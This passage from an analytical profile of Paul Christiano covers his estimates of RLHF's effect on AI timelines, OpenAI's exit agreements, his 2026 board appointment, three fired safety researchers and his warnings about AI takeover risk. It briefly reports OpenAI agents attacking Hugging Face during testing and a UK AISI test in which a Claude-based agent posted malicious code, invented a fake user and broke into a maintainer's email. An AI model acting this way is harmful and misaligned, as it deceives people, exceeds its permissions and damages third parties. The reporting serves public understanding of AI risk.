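Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion figure once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment. He had also objected that, if every important event got this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the real variation in spending. He later partly withdrew this objection because the variances of independent causes add, and variance is the square of the typical size. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes worth $10 billion each could produce that variation, because 100 × 10² = 100².

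An extra $10 billion is a 2 to 5% increase on $200 to $500 billion. If progress rose in proportion to spending, one year of that increase would bring powerful AI forward by about one to two and a half weeks. Extra money usually brings diminishing returns, and Christiano guessed that a one-year increase would bring it forward by less than a week, and a lasting increase by one to two weeks. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

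Most of the gap arises because Habryka expected much of the money to fund work aimed directly at general AI. He guessed that this made it three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by that factor gives 3 to 10 weeks. Beyond that, Habryka thought the extra investment might attract still more, and he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft. He worried that this race would also make regulation harder. Christiano put more weight on replaceability, and preferred to ask how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had moved forward in time, and by how long.

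These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. If RLHF was responsible for half of ChatGPT's effect, as Habryka thought, his estimate for RLHF would be four to eight weeks. Christiano gave no figure for RLHF's share, but if it was a tenth, his estimate would be one to three days. Both estimates would be lower still if another developer would soon have built something similar.

### Christiano's estimate of his own effect

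Long after publishing the post, Christiano added a footnote about his own effect on AI progress. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer.

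Christiano called these figures wild guesses, and they could be inaccurate even though they are roughly consistent with one another. Four years is 1,461 days, and 0.3% of that is about four days. The ranking also roughly fits, since 100 people who each contributed 0.3% would account for 30% of progress.

The footnote also covers only Christiano's personal contribution, while his critics were mostly concerned with RLHF research as a whole. It measures progress up to 2020, before RLHF had much effect on products, but their argument depends on ChatGPT, which came out at the end of 2022. Christiano addressed ChatGPT separately, writing that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week would not do major harm. He didn't explain why a week was the right figure. If RLHF brought that moment forward by several months, his estimate of a few days is probably much too low.

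In the comments, Christiano said that the bigger argument against the safety community's impact was that safety-minded people had helped train language models at all. This charge is more serious because chatbots need a language model however developers fine-tune them. Amodei, his manager and co-author in 2017, went on to lead the development of GPT-3. One online commenter guessed that OpenAI's bet on larger language models had brought ChatGPT-like abilities forward by three to seven years, far more than anyone in the exchange attributed to RLHF. Safety researchers can't take all of the credit or blame, however, because Google researchers invented the transformer, and Radford's early work at OpenAI on training it to predict text had nothing to do with alignment.

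### Whether slower progress would have helped

Christiano also questioned how much the world would have gained if AI developers had avoided RLHF. He thought people would have underestimated language models for longer, creating an overhang, and progress would have sped up abruptly when they caught on. Slower investment would have a similar effect, because spending could later grow very quickly from a lower starting point. Christiano thought it much safer for the training run that produces transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion. He also expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers could study systems that were nearly dangerous, so he considered time late in AI development more valuable than time early on.

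He told Patel that if AI development slowed by a year in 2023, he guessed faster progress later would cancel roughly half to two-thirds of the delay. The world would still gain four to six months, so by this estimate an overhang reduces the harm from speeding up AI but doesn't remove it. He also said that faster progress was still bad on balance. He thought the publicity around ChatGPT was probably bad too, but less so, because it had made governments start preparing.

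Scott Alexander raises a related objection in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He argues that if gradual releases are meant to let society adapt, a developer should wait after each release until people have adapted and researchers have learned what they can. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its chatbot in February, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander was criticising OpenAI, but his point also applies to Christiano's argument, because early warning is most useful if people slow down when they get it.

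By October 2023, Christiano thought a pause would be worthwhile even if developers later made up much of the lost time, because governments and researchers were using the time better than before. He made an exception for a pause in which companies kept building up computing power, because that would create its own overhang. His case for ignoring small speed-ups is stronger for 2018, when few people were doing much to reduce the risks, as he noted in the footnote.

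Even so, he thought making AI worse at doing what people want was a poor way to slow its development. He compared it to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones, which might reduce taxes but would make each one more harmful. The analogy leaves out part of the critics' concern, because revenue from useful AI pays for developing more powerful AI, and a better tax code doesn't finance its own expansion in the same way.

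In the interview, Christiano accepted that alignment helps make AI work and so contributes to its other harms, such as helping authoritarian governments. He said someone who thought AI was bad for reasons other than an AI takeover could reasonably conclude that alignment research does more harm than good. He disagreed because he thought alignment research would significantly reduce the risk of takeover before it sped up AI by as much as a year.

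Nielsen takes almost exactly that position in *ASI existential risk* (2025), and uses RLHF to illustrate it in a postscript. He argues that the basic danger is the destructive power that very advanced AI would give people, whether or not anyone can control the AI. Alignment makes AI more attractive to customers and governments, so companies will pay for it. They have much less reason to pay for other kinds of safety, such as stopping the spread of dangerous technologies. On this view, even successful alignment research can increase the overall risk.

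This is a stronger challenge to Christiano than the claim that RLHF will fail, because it applies even if RLHF works. But how much it counts against his early research depends on how much sooner that research made powerful AI arrive. A speedup of a few days would matter little even to someone who shares Nielsen's fears, while one of several months could matter a great deal.

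## Leaving OpenAI, founding ARC, and what he has said about OpenAI's conduct

Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Leike took over his team. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he writes that one reason he left was to return to focusing on theory.

Shortly before Christiano left, on 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, by then its vice president of research, was leaving to start a new project with a handful of colleagues. They expected the project, which became Anthropic, to focus less on products and more on research. The announcement doesn't mention Christiano, and he didn't join them. The timing alone isn't evidence that he and Amodei left for the same reasons.

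In *Announcing the alignment research center* (April 2021), Christiano wrote that he was now working full-time on ARC, a new nonprofit focused on intent alignment, which is another name for alignment as he defines it. ARC also started ARC Evals, a project to evaluate AI models, which later became the separate organisation METR. Christiano advised METR and sat on its board, but no longer has any role there. By May 2024 he was head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tests advanced models and has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His work there included evaluating model abilities that matter for national security.

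### The release of ChatGPT

In early 2023, replying to Habryka in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano called it "reasonable to think" that releasing ChatGPT was "a really destructive decision by OpenAI", though he didn't quite say he thought so himself. In the same sentence, he rejected Habryka's $10 billion estimate of the release's effect.

The remark doesn't necessarily conflict with Christiano's view that the release had brought powerful AI only a few weeks closer. He also suggested that the more important effect was probably that more people had entered the field. More competitors could make AI harder to manage even if it arrived at almost the same time.

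### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 it emerged that many former OpenAI employees might not have been free to criticise the company, which raised the question of whether Christiano was one of them.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, had obtained the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. According to her summary, quoted in Willison (2024), it barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay. This equity was often worth millions of dollars.

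*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from later that month, estimates that more than 500 people may have signed. It quotes a clause that made them liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" if they broke the terms.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI fallout* (2024), describes how OpenAI pressured people to sign. It gave one departing employee seven days, although the original contract allowed 60, and discouraged them from consulting a lawyer. When staff objected to the threat to cancel their equity, OpenAI threatened instead to exclude them from tender offers, the occasional company-organised sales that were their only practical way to turn equity into money.

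Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision, Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Mowshowitz found it implausible that Altman hadn't known, because Altman had signed incorporation documents that gave the company the power to take equity back.

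OpenAI then promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity. It also said it would release former staff from the ban on criticism, unless the company had also agreed not to criticize them. Mowshowitz doubted that this was legally binding, and pointed out that OpenAI could still exclude people from tender offers. Piper was more confident, writing in the comments on the LessWrong post that she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and hadn't received a release, apart from people with mutual agreements.

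By late 2024 there was still no clear public evidence about whether Christiano had signed. The LessWrong post listed him among several former employees in senior policy and safety jobs, and included a request that any who were free of the agreement say so. Piper guessed that those who had signed had since been released. She also doubted that OpenAI had asked everyone to sign, since Irving had never been under such an agreement.

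Garrett Baker ran a 2024 prediction market on the question. Traders gave a 6% chance that evidence would appear before 2025 showing that Christiano was not bound. One trader thought the remaining people probably weren't bound and wouldn't discuss it again that year.

Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, was more open about her own case. She had signed, but assumed the clause couldn't cover true or reasonable criticism. She sold her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, and OpenAI later released her from the clause by email. She said fear of losing money had never affected her decisions, but that having signed probably had some effect, because she wanted AI companies to trust her to keep agreements.

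In her experience, other things did more to discourage criticism. Confidentiality agreements prevent people from using what they saw inside a company. Companies can also stop cooperating with their critics, and researchers often want to be seen as neutral experts. Most of these could apply to Christiano whether or not he signed.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who had been under one of the agreements, added that people in policy and safety evaluation usually have good reason not to criticise individual companies, because doing so could make them look partisan. Other commenters replied that this makes a secret agreement worse, because outsiders can't tell whether someone is silent out of professional restraint or legal obligation.

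Christiano's ChatGPT comment shows he was willing to say something unflattering about OpenAI in public. But his mild remarks and his silence on other matters don't necessarily mean he approved.

Barnes also recommended an idea Christiano had set out in a 2018 blog post while he worked at OpenAI. A company would underline particular statements, and its employees could anonymously add public caveats or contradictions. She thought this would suit promises to pause development when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. The scheme would let outsiders check a company's promises without relying on former staff to speak up.

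### Joining the board

On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that Christiano was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes him as a director of both the nonprofit and the company. He remained a senior technical adviser at CAISI, where he would recuse himself from all model evaluations and anything else involving OpenAI.

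Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the SSC. The Foundation says the committee is responsible for governing safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch report.

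That is a substantial power, but a model can do harm before anyone decides whether to release it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and the danger that most worries Christiano could come from AI systems doing research inside the company. To reduce those risks, the committee would have to influence how OpenAI trains, tests and uses its models internally.

In a personal statement published the same day, Christiano wrote that he didn't think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He said this was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that people should judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

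His concern began with the automation of AI research, which OpenAI had predicted it might fully achieve within 18 months. Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years. Once it happened, better methods would produce more and better automated researchers, which could find still better methods. If this feedback was strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and limits on computing power, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the almost ten years since the invention of the transformer. He called the evidence very uncertain, but thought progress on that scale would produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

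Such rapid progress would also make alignment harder and leave less time to correct mistakes. If developers built superintelligence without much more robust alignment, he expected people to lose control of it permanently and thought most people could die. He put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described these figures as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a precise model.

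Christiano thought that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require coordination within and between countries. But he said companies could do a lot by themselves, including slowing down when necessary and publishing evidence about how well their safety measures work.

The French press was divided on the appointment. Rahmoune (2026), in *OpenAI : un chercheur catastrophiste sur l'avenir de l'IA rejoint le conseil d'administration*, took it as proof that OpenAI was starting to take safety seriously. Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) called it a very political signal, and not a reassuring one, because it came while OpenAI faced criticism over safety. The Foundation defended the appointment by saying that its governance is stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions, and described Christiano as an independent voice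 on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

OpenAI gains credibility from having Christiano, a prominent critic of the industry, on its board, even if he says he isn't endorsing the company. But he also gains a formal role in overseeing it, which he didn't have as an outside researcher. Which effect will be larger depends on what the committee does. One reader of his statement agreed with his standard for judging companies, but wanted explicit conditions for stopping work, independent access to evidence and protection for staff who dissent.

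### The dismissed researchers' letter

A month later, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers over what it called a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals weren't about safety concerns or speaking out.

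The researchers gave their own account in a letter to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they had followed the company's working norms as they stood at the time:

- Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said that OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies as the work went on, and that he had tried to follow them.
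- Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. He said board members and senior executives knew about this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

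All three denied leaking a story about new AI designs to The Information, a technology news site. They worried the sudden dismissals would make their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

It's hard to judge the dispute from these accounts, because OpenAI's public explanation was much less specific than the researchers' and the researchers had an obvious interest in defending themselves. But their wider concern doesn't depend on who was right about each incident. If staff can't tell what they may share with an outside evaluator, they will probably share less, even when OpenAI would have allowed it. That would make it harder for outsiders to judge the company in the way Christiano recommended.

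The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators continuing access, to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for working with external safety groups. OpenAI acted on part of this in November, when it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

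### The November warnings

In November 2026, Christiano spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him as saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and meaningful risk even within six to 12 months.

His main example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub, then invented another user to make the request look reasonable and broke into a maintainer's email. Field also reports that Christiano and Hinton described RLHF as a temporary band-aid rather than a cure. Since 2015, Christiano had expected simple versions of the method to run into trouble, so this is less of a reversal than it may sound.

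A few days later, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel published on 16 November, he said the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He said it would be significantly higher than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development continued on its current path.

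The 10% figure isn't directly comparable to the 4% he had given in September. The September figure was a specific estimate for catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, while in November he was giving a rough order of magnitude for a takeover. As a ratio, 4% is also closer to 10% than to 1%. He did seem more worried in November, however. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

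He also made his most direct public criticism of AI companies, including OpenAI, saying they should stop improving their training algorithms "right now" until they could protect them from theft. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. He argued that if a company later slowed down because its AI looked dangerous, a rival such as China could steal the models or methods and continue without it, which would put pressure on the company not to slow down. Christiano thought fixing the security problem would take at least several months, possibly six to 12.

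In 2023 he was wary of pauses during which companies kept building up computing power, and this proposal to stop only the work on algorithms could create the same kind of overhang. But a company can't take back a method once somebody has stolen it, so a pause could still be worthwhile if companies used the time to improve their security.

Christiano said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board. He admitted that few people shared his view. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but he didn't say what anyone at either company thought of the idea.
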